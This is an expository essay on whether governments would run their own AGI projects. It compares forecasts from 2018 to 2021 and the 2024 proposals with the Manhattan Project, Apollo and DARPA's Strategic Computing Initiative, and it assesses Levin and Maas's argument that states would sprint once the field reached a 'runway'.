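# Government AGI projects: what was expected before 2022 and what happened after the 2024 proposals

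## What a government AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies say openly that they are trying to build it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. All are private businesses or parts of one, which is a little odd given what people expect of the technology. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that states were far more involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications than they have been in AI. This raises the question of whether governments would leave AGI to the companies once it looked attainable.

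A government AGI project is an effort to build AGI in which a state makes the main decisions, whoever owns the machines or employs the staff. The writing and the events that bear on whether such a project was ever likely run from 2018 to 2026:

- **2018 to 2021.** A handful of researchers ask whether states would take over, absorb or outspend the leading AI developers.
- **June 2024.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, publishes the essay *Situational Awareness* and predicts a US government effort that he calls "the Project".
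- **November 2024.** The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asks Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- **January 2025.** OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate at the White House. It is a plan for AI data centers, and private investors are to supply the money.
- **2026.** The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over military uses of Anthropic's models, and in June an executive order sets up a voluntary route for developers to show the government new models before release.

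### Predictions, recommendations and programmes

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project, and the commission recommended that it start one. Such a project exists only when a government has ordered it, put somebody in charge and committed money.

These are easy to confuse, partly because the same people often have views on more than one. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They think the US government is likely to pursue a national AI project, but that the project would be too dangerous to attempt. Hastings-Woodhouse describes in some detail how to make a centralized project safer, with a board that can block training runs and a procedure for emergency pauses, but takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable.

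If someone forecasts a government project in June and a commission recommends one in November, the recommendation does not confirm the forecast. The forecast was about what the government would do, and the commission can only advise Congress. It presumably also believes that the project does not exist yet, since it is asking for one. How much the recommendation should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if a project is coming than if none is. If, to use invented numbers, the recommendation had a 60 percent chance of being made if a project is coming and a 40 percent chance if not, someone who started at a 20 percent chance of a project should move to about 27 percent. The change should be smaller if the same arguments persuaded both the commissioners and the forecaster, since their agreement would then count one set of reasons twice.

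There was a long gap between scientists' advice and government approval of the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009, Congressional Research Service) dates scientists' first proposals for faster atomic research to 1939. President Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and gave final approval that December. An observer who mistook the 1939 proposals for an approved programme would have been more than two years early, and would have been proved right only because of the world war.

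According to Stine, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank check without knowing what it was for. A government AGI project could also be kept secret, so saying that none exists can only mean that outsiders have not been able to see one.

A programme can also be cancelled after it starts. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) describes the superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator on which the department had planned to spend $4 billion. The project had a site, a contractor and an appropriation, but Congress ended it shortly after construction began.

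### Four questions, and five arrangements

Calling something a "Manhattan Project" tells a reader roughly how large and how urgent it is supposed to be. It says much less about who would be in charge. Four questions get further, and they apply equally to a prediction, a recommendation and a programme:

1. Who makes the main decisions?
2. Who owns the assets, meaning the chips, the data centers and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model)?
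3. Who pays?
4. Is AGI the stated goal?

The first question requires a definition of the main decisions, because thousands of people make decisions in any large undertaking. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo era*, quotes a former federal budget director on the functions that a government agency has no right to hand to outsiders. They include choosing the work and its objectives, setting the time and the cost, and judging afterwards whether the work succeeded. That is a reasonable list of the main decisions, but for AI it must also include release, meaning who may use the finished model and for what. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, 2026) treats custody of models and authority over their release as the central issue, and the seizure of a company as only the most extreme step a state can take.

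Questions 1 and 2 are separate because ownership and control don't always go together. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, reported this as an early finding of their work in a reply to a commenter on their essay *Soft Nationalization*. For example, a state can own shares in a company and leave the managers alone, or forbid a product launch without owning any of the company.

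Five arrangements come up again and again in the debate. The table gives their usual answers to the first three questions.

| Arrangement | Main decisions | Assets | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total nationalization | State | State | State |
| Contractor-run state programme | State, with contractors in charge of daily work | Largely state | State |
| Soft nationalization | Pass from company to state, one measure at a time | Company | Mostly company |
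| State-backed national champion | Company, with the state as patron | Company, perhaps with a state share | Both |
| Private project with state support | Company | Company | Mostly company |

The familiar case is total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control of a company or industry. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that expropriation in the United States would need approval from Congress, whereas the president can tighten export controls or block a company's dealings with foreigners without that approval.

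Soft nationalization is the growth of state control over private developers through many separate legal and financial measures, without full ownership. Cheng and Katzke (2024) introduced the term in *Soft Nationalization* to describe what the US government is likely to do, and they say they are not advocating it. The mildest measure they describe is a duty to report large training runs. Stronger measures place permanent government inspectors inside the companies, and in the strongest the state appoints directors, as it did in 2008 at the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Cheng and Katzke expect the line between regulation and nationalization to become hazy, and if every reporting rule counts, then banks and drug companies were softly nationalized long ago. It seems better to ask how many of the main decisions have moved from the companies to the state.

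In a contractor-run state programme, the government sets the goal, funds the project and usually owns the facilities, while companies or universities do the work under contract. A state-backed national champion is a private developer that the government favors over its rivals, perhaps with money, contracts or priority access to scarce chips. The government may also take a stake in the company, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel, though a stake does not by itself bring control over decisions. In a private project with state support, the government has a smaller role still. The company chooses the goal and finds most of the money, and the government helps with things such as permits, land or a public statement of support.

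Total nationalization and a contractor-run programme are both government AGI projects if they aim to build AGI. Soft nationalization becomes one if it goes far enough. A national champion usually doesn't count as one, and a private project with state support never does, regardless of its size or who announces it.

The fourth question, whether the aim is to build AGI, applies to all five arrangements. A state could take over a developer to protect its models from theft, or to stop its research altogether, and neither would be an attempt to build AGI. An army that buys AI for logistics is not trying to build AGI either. The frontier developers have been trying to build it for years with no state in charge.

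The answers can also change over time, so any judgment about a real project needs a date. Barnett and Scher say that the US government might begin a project by nationalizing existing developers, starting a separate effort of its own, or forming a public-private partnership, and they ask how a partnership might later turn into full nationalization.

### The Manhattan Project

The US government clearly made the top-level decisions in the Manhattan Project, but it is less clear who made the decisions lower down. President Roosevelt approved building the bomb, the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project through a new body called the Manhattan Engineer District, and President Truman decided to use the bomb. The government also chose to pursue both uranium and plutonium, because nobody knew which method of producing bomb fuel would work.

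But the federal government lacked the physics and manufacturing expertise to do the work itself, so the Corps managed the project and relied on universities and industry, according to the Department of Energy's guide. In the autumn of 1942, for example, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plutonium plants. *DuPont Company*, a page of the Department of Energy's online history of the project, describes the firm as hesitant. Nuclear reactors were far outside its experience, and after a week of study its engineers thought that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely.

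DuPont accepted on unusual terms. The government would pay its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, because the company had been accused of war profiteering after the First World War and wanted to avoid being accused again. The government received all patent rights and in return covered DuPont against any losses. DuPont also insisted from the start on complete control of the work, which Groves liked because he would not have to settle disputes between scientists and engineers.

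I think DuPont's "complete control" is consistent with the state being in charge. DuPont decided how to build a reactor, but it never decided whether there should be reactors at all, what they were for or what would happen to the plutonium.

The state owned most of the Manhattan Project. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government owned the land and the plants that DuPont ran. It used its war powers to take private property from landowners there. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* puts the population of the affected communities at about 1,500. The government did not take DuPont from its shareholders, and the company did some of the project's uranium processing at its own plant in New Jersey.

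The government paid for the entire Manhattan Project. Stine gives a total of $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, compared with an early estimate of about $148 million for the first years. Spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. The project had an explicit goal, but only some people were allowed to know it.

DuPont's dealings with the government after the war are perhaps the best evidence that it had stayed a private company, because a nationalized firm could not have refused work or bargained over its terms. In September 1945, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford. Groves called the decision unfortunate for the government, and the Secretary of War pleaded with DuPont's president, who politely declined. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, wanted DuPont back to work on new reactors in South Carolina. The company first demanded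 full responsibility for the facilities and a letter from Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security.

After the emergency, Congress chose to carry the arrangement over into the Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Energy still runs most of its laboratories and weapons plants through what it now calls management and operating contracts. Under these contracts, an outside organization operates a site that the government owns or controls. According to the department, such contractors have designed and produced every nuclear warhead in the US arsenal. In 1951 the commission said that it set the objectives and fitted each operation into the national program, and that it expected contractors to use their own initiative in carrying out the work.

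### Apollo

Apollo was similar, but people outside government did even more of the work. President Kennedy set the goal and deadline for a moon landing, Congress funded it, and NASA, a civilian agency, managed the program. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the number of contractor employees at 376,700 in 1965, up from 36,500 five years earlier. NASA had 36,000 civil servants by 1966, so there were roughly ten contractor employees for every government employee. In the 1960s, the agency spent between 80 and 90 percent of its budget on contracts.

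Contractors outnumbered NASA's own staff ten to one. Levine says NASA stayed in charge by employing enough scientists and engineers to know what it was buying. They planned the program and specified what each piece had to do, but with important exceptions they did not build flight hardware. They also did their own research, less for the results than to gain the experience they needed to judge the contractors and stay independent of them. Levine admits that this division of work was hard to maintain. Private firms helped define the major systems of most large programs, and NASA delegated to Boeing the job of making the parts of the Saturn V moon rocket work together.

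Ownership was more mixed than in the Manhattan Project. NASA built a new center near Houston and greatly enlarged its launch site in Florida, but it generally refused to set up factories that duplicated what industry already had, preferring to buy from companies. The Treasury paid for the program, whose goal was to land people on the Moon and bring them back.

### What "Manhattan-style" leaves open

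Contractors ran both of the programs that people cite most often when they call for a state AGI effort, and the government did not take over the companies that did the work. This matters for AGI because an objection to one arrangement may not apply to another. The objection that the frontier developers and their parent companies are too valuable for the government to buy is a good one against total nationalization, but it has little force against a program that would hire them.

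The situation now differs from 1942, however. DuPont had no bomb business to protect and did not want one, whereas frontier developers already own their models and make much of their money by selling access to them. A contract that gave the government all the intellectual property for a one-dollar fee would therefore be a very different request. Stine's comparison also depends on who the technology is for. The government was the only customer for bombs and moon rockets, but AI models have a great many customers. And everyone can recognize an explosion or a moon landing, which may not be true of the moment when an AI system reaches human level at nearly all cognitive tasks.

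Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government could compel companies to cooperate through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense. The government could use it to direct both the developers' work and the supply of computing power. This might shut down frontier training outside the government's project while leaving the companies in private hands. She adds that it is contested whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

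## What writers of 2018 to 2021 expected of states

Between 2018 and 2021, a technology investor, a Russian technologist, an Oxford doctoral student, a US government commission and a contributor to an online forum wrote about what states were doing about AI, or would do. None of them flatly predicted that a government would take ownership of a leading AI developer, though a reader who starts with the debates of 2024 could easily think such predictions were common. They mostly expected or recommended smaller measures, or discussed what a government could do if something else happened first.

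Five texts can't show what everybody thought. But these writers were unusually interested in states and AI, so if the prediction had been common, it should have appeared in their work.

### Keeping companies out of foreign hands

Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), predicted that fast progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. He thought AI could upset the balance between countries by creating huge businesses while destroying jobs, by changing warfare, and by speeding up science. The effect on science might matter most, he thought, because a country ahead in AI might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor. He expected governments to feel forced to support national champions, stop foreigners from buying AI companies and compete for talent, and he thought the race between them might bring AGI sooner.

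Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, starting with those that governments had done most often over the previous decade. The first five were funding research, setting standards, subsidizing venture capital, investing directly in companies and becoming a major customer. The next three were blocking foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships, and the last was nationalizing key companies.

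He expected much more activity at the bottom of this list over the next few years. Taken literally, that includes nationalization, which none of the other writers came as close to predicting. But the case he went on to describe was political leaders starting to ask whether they should block, or even reverse, purchases of important AI start-ups.

Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale and whether there was still a case for buying DeepMind back. He wondered if the price by then would be $5 billion or $50 billion. He saw little political support for the idea. Conservative members of parliament kept bringing up the carmaker British Leyland, which they remembered as a failed state intervention, and Labour was more interested in nationalizing railways and water companies.

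Even a successful purchase would not have been a government AGI project. Hogarth wanted DeepMind to become independent again, and eventually a non-profit international organization. The state would have paid but would not have chosen the research or decided who could use the results.

He also distinguished what he predicted from what he wanted. He called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that AI would become a global public good. In the meantime, he recommended that smaller countries such as Britain protect their AI companies, so that those countries would have some say in global questions about AI.

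### How Hogarth's predictions turned out

Hogarth gave no probabilities and only a vague timeframe, so assessing his predictions takes some judgment. He was right that states would do more to keep foreign buyers away from their AI companies. Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), describes how a US law of August 2018 reformed the committee that reviews foreign investment. In 2021, Britain passed the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers in AI and other sensitive fields.

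The trend had already started when Hogarth wrote, which makes this success less impressive. His list of recent events includes France's announcement that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and President Trump's decision to block the purchase of the chip company Qualcomm.

Hogarth's bolder prediction about antitrust failed. He expected Washington to take no action against Google and Amazon "for now", because it would care more about strengthening its position against China. Federal agencies began investigating both companies only about a year later, and Leung could already point to those investigations by mid-2019. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023.

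The antitrust prediction was also a better test of his theory than the prediction of more blocked takeovers, which someone could have made by extending the trend. Expecting the US government to leave Google and Amazon alone meant expecting rivalry with China to outweigh domestic politics, which did not happen in this case.

His other predictions are harder to score. Almost any subsidy could count as support for a national champion, though the US government's stake in Intel is a good example of the direct investment he listed. No government is publicly known to have nationalized a frontier developer by late 2026. Google still owns DeepMind, but Hogarth only asked whether Britain should buy it back, so this is not a failed prediction. He also thought researchers would probably stop publishing some key results to keep them from malicious users. The leading developers now publish much less about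 how they train their best models, although commercial secrecy probably explains much of this.

### Nationalization without ownership

Hogarth used "nationalise" in its ordinary sense. A few months later, the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, published *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, which used the word differently. The article, by Sergey Karelov, founder of the company Witology, appeared in the autumn of 2018, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *‘Special Outsider’* (2019).

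Karelov took the phrase "AI nationalism" from Hogarth. By "AI nationalization" he meant that a state and its companies would pool their resources, introduce AI at a common pace and direct the effort toward the state's economic, geopolitical and military advantage. This does not require the state to buy shares. His model was China's policy of military-civil fusion. He believed it had let China catch up with the United States in a few years and had left other countries no choice but to follow.

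This is closest to soft nationalization. It is a weaker claim than ordinary nationalization, but stronger than most of Hogarth's claims about who would be in charge.

Karelov based it on more than twenty national AI plans and strategies and claimed to find the same trend in all of them, which is hard to accept. By his own account, Japan's strategy prioritized productivity, health care and mobility, which are not obviously part of a bid for military advantage. A government can also publish a strategy without changing anything about its companies.

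In the full version of his scenario, start-ups would work for the big AI companies, the big companies for the military, and researchers wherever the military told them to. He admitted that this was hard to imagine in the United States, and said that whether it happened there would depend only on the level of threat.

AGI appears in Karelov's article only as a disaster, and no state in his forecast sets out to build it. He expected an AI arms race that would most probably end in a third world war. The other outcome he considered was a race that produced a "strong AI", which would remove both sides as unnecessary.

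### How much force a state would need

Karelov and Leung both discussed Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to process drone footage. Google was one of the contractors. About 4,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract.

Karelov thought the big AI companies would do all they could to resist working for the state, and that governments would have to push back. He quoted Sandro Gaycken, whom he described as a senior adviser to NATO, suggesting that the CIA should force Silicon Valley's developers to understand what was at stake. Leung thought the state would mostly not need force, because it could buy from other companies. Anduril, a defense contractor that specializes in AI, had begun to work on Maven, and she thought it plausible that the company was filling Google's role.

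Leung based her view on a model of how states, companies and researchers compete for control of "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses and could both create great economic value and substantially affect national security. She then checked the model against the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, and it fitted broadly but not perfectly.

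In the model, researchers make the first breakthroughs, often with state money. Companies then see business opportunities, pay for more of the research and hire the researchers, while the state becomes a customer. This can last until there is an outside change, such as growing rivalry with another country or public alarm about the technology. The state then tries to win back influence, largely through legislation. Leung placed AI in the commercial stage from 2013 onward and expected the state to try to win back influence next.

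She made three main predictions:

1. The US government would use export controls and similar tools to stop AI technology, knowledge and talent from reaching its adversaries. She expected the controls to work poorly for software and to meet opposition from companies and researchers.
2. AI companies would split into those willing to sell to the military and those unwilling. The willing ones would tend to be less visible, or less sensitive to public opinion.
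3. Researchers would lose political influence as the technology matured. Google's retreat from Maven might therefore prove an anomaly. Amazon, for example, kept selling facial recognition to government customers in 2018 although its employees had objected.

Any of these could come true without the government owning an AI company or running its research. Leung's history also gives a reason to doubt that the government could easily take control. In her case studies, the state kept more control when the industry depended on government orders, but AI companies had plenty of other customers. They also had more money to spend. Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development in 2017 and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in the 2019 federal budget. The comparison is rough because the company figures cover all their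 research.

Leung called her predictions conservative by design, because a model built from common historical patterns cannot predict exceptions. She suggested that exceptions might include AI companies becoming more powerful than any companies before them, or tension with China letting the US government marshal the companies in a far more coordinated way than she had predicted. A government AGI project would fit the second exception.

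The first prediction has held up well, since the US government has turned to export controls, although they have mainly targeted chips. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly fits the second, because Anthropic is the kind of highly visible company that Leung expected to refuse. But the dispute was over particular military uses, so companies did not divide into willing and unwilling as clearly as her prediction suggests.

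How much power the US government had over AI companies was still an open question in 2019. Dafoe (2019) listed it in a set of slides as a research question he was working on with Leung, a colleague in AI governance research, and two others. In 2021, Oxford researchers ranked the government's legal powers over AI companies.

### What the 2021 commission asked for

Among these texts, the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the most likely place to find a call for a state AGI effort. Congress created the commission to advise on AI for defense and national security, and told it to consider how to keep a technological advantage. It is a different body from the US-China commission that asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. The NSCAI submitted its report on March 1, 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security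 Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021).

*The Final Report* (NSCAI) called for substantial new spending on research and a White House body to plan technology strategy. It also called for the Defense Department to have the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, and for American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. Its chapter summaries do not propose a state program to build AGI.

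They also proposed a national research infrastructure that would give more people access to the resources AI research needs, which is almost the opposite of the Manhattan Project. The commissioners seem to have been wary of comparisons with such projects in general, and wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon."

The commission wanted the government to spend more on AI and use more of it, while other organizations continued to do much of the development. Even if Congress had adopted every recommendation, it would not have started a government AGI project.

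Hogarth came closer to imagining something on that scale. Britain planned to spend roughly £500 million on AI over several years, and he asked what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. He recalled that the US government at first ignored the physicist Leo Szilard, then built the Manhattan Project within a few years. He thought that if states changed course in a similar way, investment in AI could rise to 10 to 100 times its level at the time.

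That claim about money was conditional, and he did not say states would spend it on building AGI. He also thought countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore could in theory compete with the United States and China, because the leading companies' computing costs, then in the hundreds of millions, were small compared with government budgets. AI spending has grown enormously since 2018, but most of the new money has come from companies.

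### Why governments seemed untroubled

By the end of 2021 several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and governments did not appear to mind. Ozzie Gooen (2021) found this strange and asked about it in *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on December 23. He argued that people would notice if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal. A company far ahead in AGI might be able to break into weapons systems or dominate vital parts of the economy, yet governments treated the companies that wanted to build it much like any other exciting AI company.

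Gooen said that he was not an expert on government and had written the post quickly. He collected three explanations from an earlier discussion and replied to each:

- **The companies are wildly overconfident.** Gooen replied that many people in his own community gave them a legitimate chance of success within 10 to 50 years. He accepted that most of the rest of the world did not.
- **Governments are incompetent.** He agreed up to a point, but thought that inattention could end quickly, particularly in the United States.
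- **AGI will arrive gradually and give no single company a decisive advantage.** He was unsure. He wrote that he would hesitate to put more than a 70 percent chance on a few companies gaining a serious advantage that brought them global power. But he also found it hard to see how a company could be sure of building AGI without creating an international security problem.

The 70 percent is a limit on Gooen's confidence that AGI would make a few companies very powerful, not an estimate of the chance that a government would take them over.

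In the replies, Derek Shiller wrote that if governments thought transformative AGI was six months away, they could nationalize it or shut it down. Gooen agreed in theory, but in practice he expected one part of the government to think there was perhaps a 5 percent chance that AGI was six months away, while the parts that could act did nothing. Another commenter, David Manheim, gave an institutional reason for this inaction. He said the Defense Department is not allowed to publicly interfere in domestic business, and the FBI can only enforce existing laws. Congress could write new ones, but he considered it broken.

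Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, was more confident that governments would pay increasing attention to transformative AI as it came closer, as they had with nuclear energy, biotechnology and cryptography. He thought it was still decades away and that governments plan badly over such periods. He recommended Leung's thesis as evidence. The thesis does support the claim that states take more interest in a technology as it matures, but that interest can lead to export controls as easily as to a government takeover.

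One commenter searched the NSCAI's report for discussion of AGI and found little. He had hoped a section on adversarial AI would discuss AGI, but it covered a different topic.

Another asked Gooen what it would look like if the US government did mind. Gooen suggested several signs, including politicians talking publicly about AGI, official reports on possible scenarios, and governments hiring people who work on it. Some of these have since appeared. The US-China commission included AGI in its 2024 recommendation, and a witness told Canadian legislators about companies that expect to automate all cognitive labor, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Leung left OpenAI in 2023 for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jade Leung (engineer)*. Gooen was therefore right that official inattention might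 be temporary, though none of these signs is a government project to build AGI.

### The claims side by side

| Text | Claim | Trigger | Form of state action | Date or probability | Can events test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2018 | States will protect and favor their own AI companies | The economic, military and scientific stakes of machine learning | Mainly blocked takeovers and support for champions, with nationalization last on the list | "Next few years"; no probability | Yes for takeovers and antitrust; only loosely for champions |
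| Russian International Affairs Council (Karelov), 2018 | States will merge their AI resources with those of companies | Fear of falling behind; in the US, the level of threat | Joint civil-military complexes, with the state setting objectives | None for the merger | Partly, but he does not say how much merging would count |
| Leung, 2019 | The US government will gain more control over AI's development and spread | Rivalry with China and public concern | Export controls, other legislation and purchases from willing companies | "Coming years"; no probability | Yes for export controls; less easily for researchers' influence |
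| NSCAI, 2021 | The US government should invest more in AI and use more of it | Competition with China | Research money, shared infrastructure, chipmaking and a White House body | Defense foundations by 2025 | As a recommendation, only by whether the government followed it |
| Gooen, 2021 | Governments are ignoring companies that pursue AGI, though this could change fast | None given by Gooen; commenters suggest the nearness of AGI | None predicted; a commenter mentions nationalization or a shutdown | AGI possible in 10 to 50 years; no probability of state action | Partly, through his list of signs |

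Hogarth, Karelov and Leung expected states to act mainly because they were competing with one another, and that competition was well under way in 2018. Shiller and Belfield expected states to act once they believed AGI was near. A government can have the first reason without the second. If it fears China but doubts that AGI is coming, it has good reason to block company takeovers, restrict exports and buy AI for its army, but no particular reason to build AGI.

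Hogarth, Karelov and Leung did not predict a government AGI project, so the absence of a known one is only weak evidence against their views. It would be evidence against the idea that governments act once AGI is near, but only if governments have come to believe that AGI is near. That idea also needs a clearer account of what "near" means and why a state would then spend heavily instead of regulating or waiting. Levin and Maas tried to supply that account in 2020.

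## The 2020 argument that states would sprint for AGI

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a government might ignore AGI for years and then suddenly spend heavily on it, because money buys very little progress while the basic science is missing but a great deal once the remaining work is engineering.

The 2020 paper calls this later stage the runway. A field reaches it when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can describe the remaining problems well enough for a massively funded project to solve them within a few years. A sprint project is a state-scale crash programme that starts once a government believes the field has reached the runway.

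The atomic bomb was on its runway by 1942. Physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by about that summer, and the biggest remaining obstacle was separating and enriching uranium isotopes, according to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*.

Levin and Maas suggest that the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. They describe the difference between 1932 and 1942 in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. By 1942 the bomb had a large surface area, so one group could work on enrichment while others worked on metallurgy or explosive lenses.

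AI had almost no surface area before 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on machine intelligence, because nobody had properly formulated the problem. At the other extreme, every scientific question has been answered, and the only work left is to build the hardware or find enough computing power. The runway begins somewhere between the two, and Levin and Maas admit that its start is vague. It begins roughly when an effort the size of the Manhattan Project could cut a wait of a decade or more to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo.

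### Where the field stood in 2020

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities:

- **The runway lies ahead.** Researchers still have to discover something basic about intelligence before money can finish the job.
- **The field is already on it.** OpenAI's approach of making models larger and training them on more data is enough. GPT-3, its language model of 2020, falls short of human performance mainly because it is too small. The United States or China could then reach AGI well before OpenAI by spending more, and has either missed the chance or started in secret.
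- **There is no runway.** AGI arrives through one cheap and unpredictable discovery that makes existing systems far more capable, so huge budgets never help much.

They thought the runway most likely still lay ahead. Hardly any leading researchers claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that its methods would get there. No AI lab had multibillion-dollar annual funding, although Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. If anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was close, one of these companies would presumably have invested much more. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was spread over several years. There were no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese sprint.

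Their case against the "no runway" possibility is weaker. They point out that the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics instruments all took large-scale engineering. But these examples are all famous megaprojects, which by definition need large-scale engineering. A list of important inventions chosen regardless of project size would be a better guide to whether AGI will need a megaproject.

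### From the runway to a sprint

The argument that states would then sprint has five premises, though Levin and Maas don't number them:

1. AGI becomes an engineering problem that a few years of massive funding could solve.
2. States notice.
3. They think that getting there first would bring a decisive advantage.
4. The cost is beyond private means, so only a few rich states can pay it.
5. Each of these states fears that another will start first.

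Levin and Maas claimed only that it was plausible that states would sprint for AGI. They gave no date or probability, and mainly wanted researchers to find better ways to tell how close the field was to the point where such a sprint could begin.

Levin and Maas expected states to change their behaviour suddenly. In 2020, governments could fairly easily support international cooperation on AI, because it was good publicity and abandoning it would have gained them little more than, say, better tools for cyberwarfare. Levin and Maas worried that people working on AI governance would mistake this for lasting restraint. They thought the restraint depended on states believing that no amount of money would get them to AGI. Once states believed that enough money would, the reasons for restraint would mostly disappear.

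A state that wrongly believes AGI is within reach has the same reason to sprint as one that is right. Levin and Maas accept this, and say their scenario would be worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten sprints were premature. So for predicting what governments will do, their beliefs about whether AGI is within reach are more useful than the truth of those beliefs.

Levin and Maas allowed that a state might sprint for AGI by secretly supporting private companies, and that the computing could happen in many places. Scientists would not have to be isolated at a remote government site, as at Los Alamos. The possibility of secret support makes the argument harder to test, because such support may look like ordinary investment from outside. A sprint in this sense is also a broader category than a government AGI project, since the company's managers might keep making the main decisions.

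### Is AGI enough like the bomb?

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Halina and Martin (2019) had already disputed the comparison that the argument starts from. Two of their five differences concern the science. The Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. There was also no agreed way to recognize AGI, while the bomb was a well-defined goal. Researchers who study animals can't even agree on what counts as general intelligence in them.

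Levin and Maas largely agreed with this essay about the state of the science, but replied that the differences "need not remain true forever". That reply is fair, since their claim was about a later stage of research.

The point about principles looks weaker now than it did in 2019. AI systems have improved enormously without a theory of how intelligence works, so engineers may not need one to make progress, though they do need to know what to build next.

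The point about goals has held up better, and US energy research shows why it matters. The oil embargo of 1973 posed a serious threat, but as Stine explains, the government never set itself a single concrete goal like building the bomb or landing on the moon. It wanted more varied energy sources, marketable technologies and less environmental damage, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Spending peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the peak for either of the earlier programmes. A government alarmed about AI could similarly divide its money between chips, military software and research grants without trying to build AGI.

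It is also unclear how suddenly the runway would appear. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, discussed the investor Kai-Fu Lee's claim that the difficult, abstract part of AI research was mostly over. Lee was talking about AI products and not AGI, but his claim has the same form as a claim that the field has reached the runway. The review argued in response that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations, and that these were still coming.

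If AGI research continues like that, its surface area will grow gradually, and there may be no particular moment when a state's answer changes from no to yes. Levin and Maas said a sudden change was possible if progress depended mainly on a few theoretical breakthroughs rather than on inputs that scale smoothly. Progress since 2020 has looked more like smooth scaling.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

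A government can also mistakenly believe there is a runway. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative to try to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its cost at $1 billion over ten years. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records.

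DARPA had something like a roadmap. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, drew it as a pyramid with shared research infrastructure at the bottom, then microchips, computer designs and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Advances in each layer would make the next one possible. Kahn believed all the main fields were ready for big improvements. Japan had announced a rival programme to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which worried Congress. The Reagan administration was also spending more on defence research.

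Work on the middle of the pyramid went well. Computers became much faster, and DARPA helped prove that machines with very many processors working in parallel were practical. But most AI software could not make good use of these machines. The programme relied on expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Researchers could build one for a particular task but not one that worked for many tasks. By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly dropped machine intelligence and was pursuing faster computers for their own sake.

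Roland and Shiman contrast this with Apollo. A good manager can assemble a spacecraft from parts that exist or are within reach, but DARPA needed parts that nobody had invented, and no plan could connect those in advance. Levin and Maas similarly say that DARPA misjudged its position on the runway, and *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

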